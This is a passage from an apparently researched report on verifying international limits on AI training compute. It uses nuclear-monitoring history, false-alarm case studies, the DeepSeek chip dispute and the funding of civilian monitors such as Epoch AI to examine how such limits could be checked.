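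The largest data centers won't shrink, because developers use efficiency gains to train more capable models. But monitors would lose sight of a capability that only the largest developers could reach a few years earlier, and a fixed threshold would no longer cover it. After three years of 6x annual gains, the capability in the example would take about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the level at which the draft treaty would ban training.

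*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitoring smaller clusters until the approach became infeasible. It rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, but a failure to track existing chips as only difficult to reverse. States could in principle find and collect missing chips, but they can't make researchers forget a method. The paper also points out that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 chips can run on a few. If somebody steals or publishes a dangerous model, monitors would have to look for those few chips instead of a large cluster.

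### Whether compute limits software progress

The shrinking-cluster calculation is too pessimistic if software can't improve much without more compute, because an agreement that capped chips would then also slow algorithmic progress.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, provides the best evidence for this. It compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at different scales. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 compute levels. A better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest. On this view, much of what looked like steady invention came from a couple of ideas whose benefits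 grew as developers bought more chips.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* makes a similar distinction between innovations that depend on compute and those that don't. It credits the transformer with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. Researchers also need compute to find out which ideas work. Engineers at leading companies say that many methods that do well in small experiments fail in large ones.

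One reply is that Gundlach and colleagues ran tiny experiments, training models with at most 10^18 FLOP and extrapolating to 10^23. They also left out post-training and did not test data improvements, which Epoch AI suspects have produced most of the recent gains. Models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale does. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests several ways around a shortage of compute, including better predictions from small experiments and progress that needs no experiments.

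AI systems might also do the research themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether this could make progress accelerate indefinitely with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. It does in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. But the model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it can't show whether that compute is the bottleneck.

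Epoch's newsletter leans toward the view that the bottleneck is strong, which seems reasonable for the discovery of new methods. A strong bottleneck is less reassuring about methods that already exist. Epoch reads Gundlach and colleagues' results as implying an efficiency gain of 2.23-fold a year at 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, the 37,000-chip run would still fall below 10 MW in about 19 months and shrink to about 3,300 chips in three years. A chip cap might slow the decline further, since the historical rate comes from years when compute was growing quickly, but nobody has measured progress under a cap.

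### Checking limits on research

If chip limits don't slow software progress enough, an agreement might also have to restrict research, as the draft treaty would. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a workshop paper from June, examines how governments could verify compliance with such restrictions, but not which research they should ban.

The main difficulty is that much of this research needs very little equipment. Scher cites Barnett's study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s could do that much computation in about four days at 35% utilization. Scher considers clusters of this size effectively undetectable. Testing an idea at large scale would take more chips and be easier to notice.

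The researchers relevant to frontier development are scarcer than small clusters. Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands of them, which is few enough for an inspectorate to track. He also guesses that a credible ban would cut total research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people and investors obey the law, though he calls this figure speculative. The reduction would matter less if AI systems could do the research, since they are easy to copy and much harder to find than people.

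Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. The last column of the table goes beyond his paper, which has governments in mind.

| Target | Number | Examples | Cooperation needed | What civilians could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants | The state's, for interviews and searches | Receive tips; follow publications and conferences |
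| Declared organizations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, research records | The organization's, in most cases | Test released models |
| Declared chips | 5 | Reviews of training code and data, monitoring of what models are asked to do | The chip owner's | Very little |
| Spread of knowledge | 3 | Security for algorithms and for models that can do AI research | Developers' and governments' | Report leaks and new public releases |

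One of the more promising mechanisms relies on a violator's need for large computing clusters. A covert team could develop a new algorithm on a few hidden chips but would want a large cluster to make full use of it. Under the agreement, most large clusters would have inspectors, who could review the code of every big training run for undisclosed methods. This check would miss an algorithm that the team used only on its hidden chips.

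Civilians could help most with research that isn't kept secret. Some researchers might openly defy a ban for ideological reasons and publish their results. Scher notes that the IAEA already collects scientific literature as part of safeguards, and a university group could do the same for AI papers and code. This wouldn't reveal a well-run secret program, because such a program would publish nothing.

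Testing models might reveal more. If chips and research were both frozen, a new model that was much better than its predecessors would need an explanation. Ho, Denain and colleagues used artificial data to test their capability scale as an alarm for faster progress. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. But when there was no acceleration, it still went off 38% of the time on average. A monitor could use such an alarm to decide which developer to question, but not to accuse anyone. It would also miss any model that its developer kept private.

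### What happened with weapon designs

Nuclear monitors have similar trouble detecting bomb design, which takes physicists, computers and tests with ordinary explosives, all of which have other uses. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated set of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. This conclusion came twelve years later and relied heavily on documents from governments. Civilians studying satellite images could examine a suspected test building, but not the design calculations.

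Governments did try to control the knowledge. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone produces it (the "born secret" rule). Secrecy probably slowed other countries down, but it could not stop competent physicists from working out the basics. In an experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory from 1964 to 1967, a few young physicists with no weapons experience produced a credible bomb design from public sources.

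International controls concentrated on fissile material because a state cannot build a bomb with a design alone. The case for controlling chips follows the same reasoning, with chips in place of fissile material and algorithms in place of bomb designs.

The nuclear comparison fails here because better algorithms reduce the compute requirement much faster than better weapon designs have reduced the plutonium requirement. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and analysts commonly assume about 4 kg for later weapons. Decades of improvement thus reduced the requirement by roughly a third, and physical limits prevent it from falling much further. An accounting system that can detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, the quantity the IAEA uses for planning, therefore stays useful for decades. Better algorithms can reduce the compute requirement by more than a third in a few months,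 and nobody knows of a minimum. Chip accounting would have to become more precise every year to give the same assurance.

### One cluster, many uses

Knowing that a cluster exists and how large it is isn't enough to show a violation, because the same chips can train a model, handle customer requests and simulate proteins within a day. The 37,000 chips in the example equal about 3% of Colossus 2's capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, large AI sites typically use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, so a forbidden run of that size could be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in power use.

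Enrichment plants are also dual-use, but inspectors can measure the product. Reactor fuel usually contains 3% to 5% uranium-235, and weapons material about 90%. In early 2023, IAEA samples from Fordow contained particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60%. Iran said the particles came from unintended fluctuations. The inspectors could not disprove this from the particles alone, but they could question Iran about an objective measurement.

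In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe a treaty that banned Soviet SS-20 missiles but permitted the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors measured neutrons to tell them apart. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable measurement that would reveal harmful outcomes in advance. Tests of a finished model come closest, but they measure its capabilities rather than the training compute that an agreement might limit.

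*Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, introduces two terms that help explain why some technologies are harder to control than others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how deeply the technology is built into both the armed forces and the civilian economy. When uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors need closer access, and if the technology is also highly integrated, that access exposes more unrelated secrets. Low distinguishability combined with high integration is the worst case for an agreement, because inspectors then need the access that states least want to give.

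Missile silos are easy to distinguish from civilian facilities and have little connection to civilian life. Biotechnology is at the other extreme on both measures, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) places large AI clusters between the two. Their power supply and cooling are visible, but one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. That placement seems right for finding a cluster, but a limit on training requires determining how the cluster is used, and in that respect AI is much closer to biotechnology.

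Engineers might be able to make large training runs easier to distinguish from serving customers. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry answers to customers, but not the large volumes of data that chips exchange in a big training run. Inspectors could then check the wiring without seeing any code. Civilians would still have to trust the inspectors, because the wiring is indoors. The design would also do little to stop small training runs, which efficiency gains make more useful every year.

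Daley also warns that better monitoring can make states less willing to accept it. Records of chip use could reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing, or when a company is training its next model. A state that fears this will restrict access, which raises doubts about its compliance and leads its rivals to demand more access. Civilian monitors largely avoid this problem because they use evidence already available outside the facility. They don't avoid it entirely, since Daley notes that analysts can combine data on power use, satellite images, hiring and publications to infer a developer's schedule.

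## False alarms and retracted claims

Analysts who combine scattered evidence can also build a convincing case against someone who has done nothing wrong. Civilians, governments and international inspectors have all raised false alarms about nuclear programs.

### The Kara Sea earthquake

On 16 August 1997, seismometers in Scandinavia and Russia recorded a small shock near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. Two days later, the CIA sent senior officials a classified alert that Russia had probably conducted a nuclear test, despite having signed a treaty banning them the year before. Smith (1997) reports in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* that the State Department summoned the Russian ambassador. The accusation became public at the end of the month.

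The CIA had reason to be suspicious. Satellite photographs showed test equipment going into the ground at the site, with cables leading to nearby buildings, and the shock came close to 5 a.m., when a test might have been scheduled. But within an hour, computers at a monitoring center in Virginia had placed the shock out at sea. The CIA's committee of specialists thought it had probably happened at sea but could have been at the test site. Whoever drafted the alert dropped that qualification and mistakenly listed the coordinates of an old nuclear test.

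Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, explain why seismologists were confident that it was an earthquake. A shock sends out fast pressure waves and slower shear waves, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. At a research station in northern Finland, the gap was about eight seconds longer than it had been for a Soviet test in 1990. Over such distances, each extra second means roughly 10 kilometers:

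8 seconds × 10 km per second ≈ 80 km farther away

That put the shock under the Kara Sea, where the water is about 400 meters deep and a secret test would have needed an enormous drilling operation. The pressure waves were also weak compared with the shear waves, as they are in earthquakes, and an aftershock followed four hours later. The nearest station in the treaty's own network was out of service that day, so seismologists relied on the Finnish station, part of an earthquake research network.

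Norwegian scientists told the Pentagon on 21 August that the shock had been offshore. The CIA's committee accepted this in early September, but the Pentagon then withdrew permission for the monitoring center's director to present his data at a conference. On 4 November, eighty days after the shock, the CIA announced that the shock had not been nuclear, according to Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). Even then, the CIA would not call it an earthquake. Russia had demanded an apology, RFE/RL reported.

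### The textile factory at al-Hasakah

In 2006 a Kuwaiti newspaper claimed that Syria had a secret nuclear program in the city of al-Hasakah. IAEA investigators already suspected that Abdul Qadeer Khan's network had another government customer, and they searched satellite images of the Middle East for signs of one. In al-Hasakah they found a large hall and three smaller buildings, arranged almost exactly as in the enrichment plant plans that Libya had bought from Khan. Even the covered parking lots looked alike, according to an Associated Press story of 1 November 2011 carried by Lincoln Daily News (2011).

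Jeffrey Lewis heard that reporters were asking about the site and wrote about it a week before the story appeared. In Arms Control Wonk's *Hasaka Spinning Factory* (2011), he matched the satellite image to photographs on a textile company's website and concluded that the site was probably a textile factory. He acknowledged that Syria might have converted the buildings from some other use.

One of his readers commented that the factory had once had East German machines. The German journalist Paul-Anton Krüger telephoned suppliers of textile machinery and reached Jürgen Grobe, who replied, "I built that thing!" Grobe had supervised the construction from 1981 to 1984 and described the layout before he saw the satellite image. The main hall held more than 75,000 spindles. The three smaller buildings stored cotton, polyester and finished goods, which explained their different sizes.

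Lewis then found a satellite image from May 1984 that showed the factory already standing. Khan's first documented approach to a foreign customer came in January 1984, far too late for him to have influenced the design. Lewis published these findings in *Closing The File On Hasaka* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011), three days after the Associated Press story.

The suspicion had lasted much longer inside the IAEA, which had asked to visit the factory more than two years earlier and never received an answer from Syria. According to AP's *Engineer*, investigators wanted to see the site even after Grobe spoke. The claim had also begun to influence policy advice. The Washington Institute's *Syrian Centrifuge Plant* urged the US government to use the "new revelations" to press Syria for inspections. It also suggested a sensible test, which was to measure the thickness of the factory's concrete floor.

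Lewis thinks the Associated Press did everyone a service by publishing the allegation. Officials had been sharing it privately, where nobody who knew about spinning machines could challenge it.

### The 3,000 Chinese warheads

On 30 November 2011, The Washington Post reported on a 363-page study of China's military tunnels by students at Georgetown University, supervised by Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official. The students suggested that China might have up to 3,000 nuclear warheads, compared with the usual estimate of about 250. A senior US defense official said the Pentagon had noted the findings but that there was "no change in our assessment", according to AFP's *US experts skeptical over report on China nuclear force* (2011).

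Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists went to Hong Kong and to a library in California to find out where the warhead figures came from. *The Sources of Karber's Sources* (Kulacki, 2011) and *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (Lewis, Arms Control Wonk, 2011) reconstruct the chain of sources behind them.

| When | What happened to the figures |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Bradley Hahn, a US naval officer, estimated in a British journal that China had produced about 1,230 warheads |
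| 1995 | Two Hong Kong magazines with the same staff printed very similar figures, one of them updating the total |
| Mid-1990s | A mathematics professor summarized one of the articles in an online forum, and an anonymous user added an incorrect list of nuclear plants |
| Later | An essay under a Singapore student's name repeated the forum material |
| By 2011 | Chinese bloggers discussed the figures, and Karber presented their posts as Chinese statements |

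The figures that seemed to come from several Chinese sources therefore probably all came from one American estimate. The evidence of copying is strong but circumstantial. Hahn divided the arsenal into 44% bombs, 34% strategic missiles, 20% tactical missiles and 2% mines, and the magazine gave 40%, 34%, 25% and 1% for the same categories. People also came to believe that the figures were from a leaked Chinese military document. Lewis blames the professor's summary for this, whereas Kulacki says the magazine article itself made the claim.

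Plutonium provides an independent check. Leaked US estimates put China's total production at 1.7 to 2.8 tonnes, and Lewis allows 4 to 8 kg per warhead. The midpoints give his likely maximum, and the most generous combination gives his upper bound:

2,250 kg ÷ 6 kg ≈ 375 warheads

2,800 kg ÷ 4 kg = 700 warheads

His upper bound is a little too firm, because outside estimates of the plutonium ran as high as 5 tonnes, enough for 1,250 warheads, though that is still less than half of 3,000. The Carnegie Endowment offered another explanation for the tunnels, arguing that a government as worried about attack as China's might well build thousands of miles of them to protect a small force.

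Kulacki published his account a week after the newspaper story and ten weeks after Karber had presented the figures at a seminar. Karber said that neither he nor anyone else in arms control had any idea how many warheads China had. But the plutonium estimates did limit how many it could have, even though they could not give an exact number.

### Lavizan-3

On 24 February 2015, the exile group that had publicized Natanz said that Iran had been enriching uranium since 2008 at another secret site, a set of underground laboratories in the suburbs of Tehran that it called Lavizan-3. It showed images from Google Maps and a photograph of a thick vault door. Iran and six world powers then had five weeks left to agree on the outline of a nuclear deal, and the group's spokesman said it was "absolutely senseless" to continue the talks (AFP, *Iran opposition unveils secret Tehran nuclear site*, 2015).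 The next day, the US secretary of state, John Kerry, told Congress that the government was "well aware of" the facility (The Washington Times, 2015), but he did not say what it was for.

A website soon claimed that the photograph came from the product page of an Iranian company that makes such doors. NCRI-US replied in *Iran Regime's Hysteric Reaction to NCRI* (2015) that its informants had obtained the picture first and that the company had built the door for Lavizan-3. But by the group's own account, the picture was taken before the door left the workshop, so it could not show where the door went.

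In *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story*, Baxter (2015) examined a decade of satellite images and saw no electrical substation, no entrance for trucks, and no patches where warm air from underground had melted the snow. The lead lining that the group described would be pointless, because a few sheets of paper can stop the alpha particles that uranium emits. The lack of a substation is weaker evidence than it looks, since even the 3,000 centrifuges at Fordow probably need less than a megawatt. A better argument is that the ground above the supposed halls had not changed since 2004, although the group said Iran had built them between 2004 and 2008.

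Lewis and Krüger found a recent visitor to the site, who confirmed Iran's explanation that it produced identity documents. The visitor could have missed a hidden basement, but this account and the undisturbed ground together leave little reason to believe the claim. Lewis announced the finding in March, and the negotiators reached an outline agreement on 2 April.

### How the mistakes arose

Each of these four mistakes has a counterpart in research on AI.

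| Kind of error | Nuclear case | AI counterpart | A check that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to a template | al-Hasakah | Epoch AI mistaking Fairwater's condensers for cooling towers | Ask how many ordinary sites would match too |
| Circular source | 3,000 warheads | One chip estimate repeated by several outlets | Find the earliest version |
| Tip from an interested party | Lavizan-3 | A company's claim about a competitor | Look for evidence the party did not supply |
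| Ambiguous signal | Kara Sea | Nvidia's Singapore invoices; Microsoft's canceled leases | List the innocent explanations and test them |

People outside government made two of the nuclear errors, the warhead estimate and Lavizan-3. Government analysts were responsible for the Kara Sea alert, and IAEA investigators for the suspicion about al-Hasakah. Civilians helped correct all four, though Norwegian and British government scientists did much of the work on the Kara Sea. This record probably makes civilians look more reliable than they are, because it leaves out any false alarm that nobody has refuted.

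### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detection method produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose a monitor screens 10,000 buildings, of which 5 are undeclared data centers. The method recognizes 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

true hits = 5 × 0.9 = 4.5

false alarms = 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

share of flagged buildings that are real = 4.5 ÷ 104.5 ≈ 4%

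The monitor's list of roughly 104 flagged buildings would include 4 or 5 real data centers. Anyone who accused a building's owner on this evidence alone would be wrong about 96% of the time. For half of the flagged buildings to be data centers, the method could wrongly flag only about one ordinary building in 2,200.

A second check with the same error rates would cut the list to about five buildings, four of them real. But this works only if the two checks fail for different reasons. Two analysts who count fans in the same image may both mistake an ice rink for a data center. A chip purchase linked to the address would be separate evidence.

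A good tip also helps by raising the starting odds. In the example, a building chosen at random has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being an undeclared data center. If a reliable informant's tip raises that chance to 1 in 10, the same satellite match then raises it to about 91%. At al-Hasakah, the tip was a newspaper claim of unknown origin, and the investigators had searched images of a whole region for a building that resembled a plan, so a close match was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

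Seismologists have a similar problem. According to Smith, the test-ban network was designed to sort through about 20,000 disturbances a year, so wrongly flagging 1% of them would produce 200 false alarms a year. Seismologists can rule out most disturbances because they are too deep to be tests or, like the Kara Sea shock, in an implausible place. A building's location seldom rules it out as a data center. At the same 1% rate, a search of just the smaller American buildings with cooling towers would produce over 1,000 false alarms.

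Where monitors look also affects who gets accused. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* describes a cycle in which analysts buy images of countries that the United States and its allies already distrust, publish what they find, and prompt investigations that raise further questions. If monitors check ten times as many buildings in one country as in another, they will produce about ten times as many false alarms there, even if neither country has broken a rule.

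### DeepSeek's chips and its $5.6 million model

The best-known disputed claims about AI computing concern the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In December 2024, its technical report on a model called V3 said that training had taken 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had designed for China. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million hours × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

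The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report said that its $5.6 million training cost excluded earlier research and experiments. But when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025, many commentators treated that figure as the whole cost of matching American developers. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI would need fewer chips than they had expected.

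Some Americans suspected that DeepSeek was hiding its real resources. On 23 January, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s. He said it could not talk about them because of US export controls. He gave no evidence, and Scale AI, which supplied training data to American developers, had an interest in how the US government saw Chinese competition.

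On 31 January, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a more careful estimate that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It warned that these were not all H100s. It estimated about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, with H20s making up most of the rest. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023 and the H20 until April 2025, so only the H100s, about a fifth of the total, would suggest smuggling. Wang may have reported a figure for all Hopper chips as a figure for H100s, but he did not name his source. Readers could not check SemiAnalysis's breakdown either.

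The claims about chips and cost do not contradict each other. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 2,048 chips, and a company with 50,000 chips can use 2,048 of them for one run. The cost figure also passes a rough test, because the earlier calculation from V3's parameters and training data gave about 2.6 million chip-hours, within 7% of what DeepSeek reported. The mistake was to compare the cost of one run with other companies' entire budgets. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, thinks the final run may account for a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model. If so, the whole program would have used at least $28 million of compute at DeepSeek's assumed price, before salaries.

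Later statements have not settled how many restricted chips DeepSeek had. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that the company had large volumes of H100s, while Nvidia said its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Nvidia's statement is weak evidence because the company later changed its account of smuggling. In a *Nature* paper that September, DeepSeek said that turning V3 into R1 had cost $294,000 on 512 H800s, and acknowledged owning some A100s. None of these statements gives a full count of DeepSeek's chips. The claim of 50,000 H100s remains unproven and is probably too high, but DeepSeek may well have had a smaller number.

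By 2026 there was a risk of the opposite mistake, in which a monitor might take "trained on Huawei chips" to mean the whole process and wrongly stop looking for smuggled Nvidia chips. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for some of the training of its V4 model, and in July a leaked transcript quoted DeepSeek's founder telling investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 of them. Cunningham calculates that this many chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of its post-training, but finds that this does not establish where V4's pre-training took place. DeepSeek still appears to keep Nvidia chips for its most important runs.

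### What a wrong accusation costs

Nuclear agreements give an accused state some way to clear its name. The IAEA can visit a site, take samples and report to its board. The test-ban treaty provides for on-site inspections if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agree. But the treaty has never entered into force, so nobody could use this procedure in 1997.

Inspectors cannot always end a dispute. Suspicion about al-Hasakah persisted because Syria stayed silent. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program in Iraq, and the United States and Britain invaded that month anyway. But after the invasion, anyone could compare the governments' claims with the inspectors' reports.

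Under an AI agreement without inspectors, an innocent state would find it much harder to disprove an accusation. It could invite journalists into a suspected building, but they could not tell from looking at racks of chips what the chips had been doing last month. It could release the computer logs, but these might expose commercial or military secrets, and its accusers might call them forged. An accused company could lose customers or access to foreign chips long before anyone settled the accusation.

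A false alarm could also cause a real violation. If a government believed its rival had started a forbidden training run, it might start one itself, and a correction as slow as the CIA's could come too late to stop it.

Opponents of an agreement can use a false alarm even after it has been refuted. Richards and Kim thought the Kara Sea event showed how well the monitoring worked, since seismologists had located and identified such a small shock. Others used it to argue that nobody could verify the test ban. Daley gives an earlier example from 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check suspicious shocks and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not findings from seismology. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

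Daley's model of an AI agreement therefore includes a joint secretariat that could ask for access when evidence suggests a violation. Without such a body, governments should at least agree in advance on who will judge ambiguous evidence and how quickly an accused party must respond.

### Ways to reduce the damage

Monitors can start by saying how sure they are and what else might explain the evidence. Lewis did this in his first post on al-Hasakah, and he also asked why anyone had suspected the factory. Seismologists draw an ellipse around a shock's estimated location that should contain the true location 90% of the time. Every reasonable version of the Kara Sea ellipse lay entirely offshore. But stating confidence helps only if later accounts include it. Policymakers received the CIA specialists' view without its qualifications. A monitor should put the main doubt in the headline finding,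 where a journalist can't easily leave it out.

Independent replication catches more errors if the second analyst uses different evidence. The Finnish seismic station and Krüger's phone calls were independent of the original claim, but five bloggers repeating one magazine were not. Daley recommends that verification tests have threat models agreed beforehand, disclosed funding, independent replication and a jointly trusted panel for secret material. Civilian groups could adopt most of this now by asking a group in another country to examine the raw images before publication.

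Contacting the accused first takes little effort and often works. A building's owner may provide an explanation within hours that anyone can check. But a warning gives a violator time to hide evidence, and chips are much easier to move than a reactor. Krüger avoided this problem at al-Hasakah by calling suppliers and the engineer instead of the Syrian government. Monitors could similarly call builders and equipment makers. If they must approach the owner, they should first save the web pages and buy the images they need, then allow a day or two for a reply. They should not seek comment from anyone a government might punish for answering.

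Published corrections matter because some errors will get through anyway. In 2021 Fox News reported possible concealment near Sanjarian, a former Iranian weapons site, relying on an analysis supported by a consultant to the Institute for Science and International Security. The excavation and its covering turned out to be a set for an Iranian television series. In *Just What is Going on at Sanjarian?*, Albright and Burkhard (2021) admitted that the institute had not checked the analysis well enough. But most of the article defends the analysts' motives and attacks Iran, and its title does not mention the correction. An Iranian diplomat had already used the mistake to dismiss the story, without mentioning the site's history.

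The institute had done better the year before. Less than three months after the first version, Albright, Burkhard and Pabian (2020), in *Abadeh is Marivan*, put "revised and updated" in the title and said at the start that new information and feedback had required a major revision. By contrast, Lewis says Karber removed the disputed warhead total from his slides and replaced it with annual production figures from the same source. The Washington Post did not publish letters from Lewis or Kulacki, so its readers may never have seen the rebuttal.

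### Real violations that people dismissed

A monitor who is too afraid of false alarms will miss real violations. In the example of 10,000 buildings, flagging only buildings that fail two checks removes almost all the false alarms but lowers the chance of catching each real data center from 90% to 81%.

After the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, respected civilians doubted an accusation that turned out to be true. At least 64 people died. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, while Soviet officials blamed infected meat. In the 1980s, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against such weapons, found the Soviet account plausible. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military was responsible. Meselson led a team to the city, mapped where the victims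 had been, and showed that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory on a single day. He corrected his mistake with excellent evidence, but only after the Soviet Union had collapsed and he could interview the families.

The dispute over Parchin, an Iranian military site, is less settled. The IAEA had information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber in a building there for explosive tests related to nuclear weapons. SIPRI's *Cutting Through the Fog on Possible Military Dimensions to Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2016) argues that a widely used drawing of the chamber showed reinforcing fins that never existed. It suggests that someone misread a blurry photograph of a smaller chamber, mistaking a timber underneath for a fin. It also quotes the IAEA as saying that the building was empty when IAEA officials entered in 2015.

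Finding the building empty in 2015 could not establish what had been there in 2003, and the IAEA said extensive work at the site since 2012 had undermined its ability to verify anything. In 2018 Israel announced it had seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents. The Institute for Science and International Security says the archive's papers and photographs show that Parchin was a key part of a program to build five weapons. Israel is an interested party and Iran has called the archive a fabrication, so the documents need the same scrutiny as the exile group's door. Still, they make it much harder to dismiss the suspicions about Parchin, even if the drawing was wrong.

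People also dismissed China's silo fields as wind farms in 2021, but sharper images soon proved them wrong. Monitors can't always settle a claim that quickly, so they should distinguish claims they have disproved from claims they could not confirm, and keep the images and notes from both. If new documents or witnesses appear years later, as they did for Sverdlovsk and Parchin, someone can reopen the case.

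## Funding, government links and access to data

Civilian monitors need steady funding to keep images and notes for decades. They also depend on satellites that others own and on officials with the legal power to follow up on their findings.

### Where nuclear monitors get their money

The MacArthur Foundation supported research centers, university programs and some grassroots groups working on nuclear risks for more than forty years (Arms Control Association, *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*). It gave about $100 million from 2015 to 2020 (MacArthur Foundation, *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis*) and estimated that it provided about 45% of philanthropic funding for such groups. In early 2021 it announced that it was leaving the field. The program's head said that MacArthur's large programs were always temporary and that a midpoint review had led to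 the decision (Inside Philanthropy, *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*). *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) forecast a gap of about $5 million a year after the last grants ended in 2023, even with new funders such as Longview Philanthropy. That is about the price of eighteen of the servers in the Earthmade smuggling case. Even so, grantees said in 2024 that nuclear work was suffering more than the other fields MacArthur was leaving (Inside Philanthropy, *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*). Governments provide some of the remaining funding. Austria's foreign ministry co-founded the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, and Switzerland supported the center's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026).

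### Who pays for AI monitoring

AI monitoring also relies heavily on one donor. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave Epoch AI about $2 million in 2022 and about $7 million in 2023. It has also supported the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, and provided the $55 million that CSET opened with in 2019.

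Data sources are concentrated too. Koopmanschap and Barten built their balance of the world's chips on Epoch's estimates, and many other researchers use the same figures. If Epoch lost its main funder, several seemingly independent monitors would lose their best source.

Older institutions have a wider mix of donors. The Federation of American Scientists has funded its nuclear work with grants from several foundations, including MacArthur. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) takes money from foundations, governments, defense contractors and technology companies. CNAS could survive the loss of any one donor, but more of its donors have a stake in chip policy.

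Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Readers of Epoch's figures on Anthropic should know this, though it doesn't show that anyone has influenced an estimate. Such conflicts may become more common now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. Some of its employees and early backers will probably give money to AI research groups, and would have a stake in those groups' findings.

Epoch AI also sells custom research and advice. This income makes it less dependent on donors, but AI companies and their investors are obvious customers.

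### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch's best-known funding dispute concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark it introduced in November 2024, made up of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed at the same time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

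Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, so critics asked whether it could have trained the model on them. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake. He said its contract had barred it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was holding some back as a check.

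In April 2025, Epoch tested OpenAI's public release of o3, which solved only about 10% of the problems. Epoch was willing to publish this result even though it embarrassed a funder. The lower score doesn't prove cheating, because the December result came from a different version with more computing time, and the set of problems had also changed.

The secrecy probably did more harm than the money. If Epoch had a similar contract with a data center's owner, a rival government could dismiss its estimate of that site as soon as the contract became public, even if the estimate was good. Monitors should therefore refuse any contract that stops them from naming the client.

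### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

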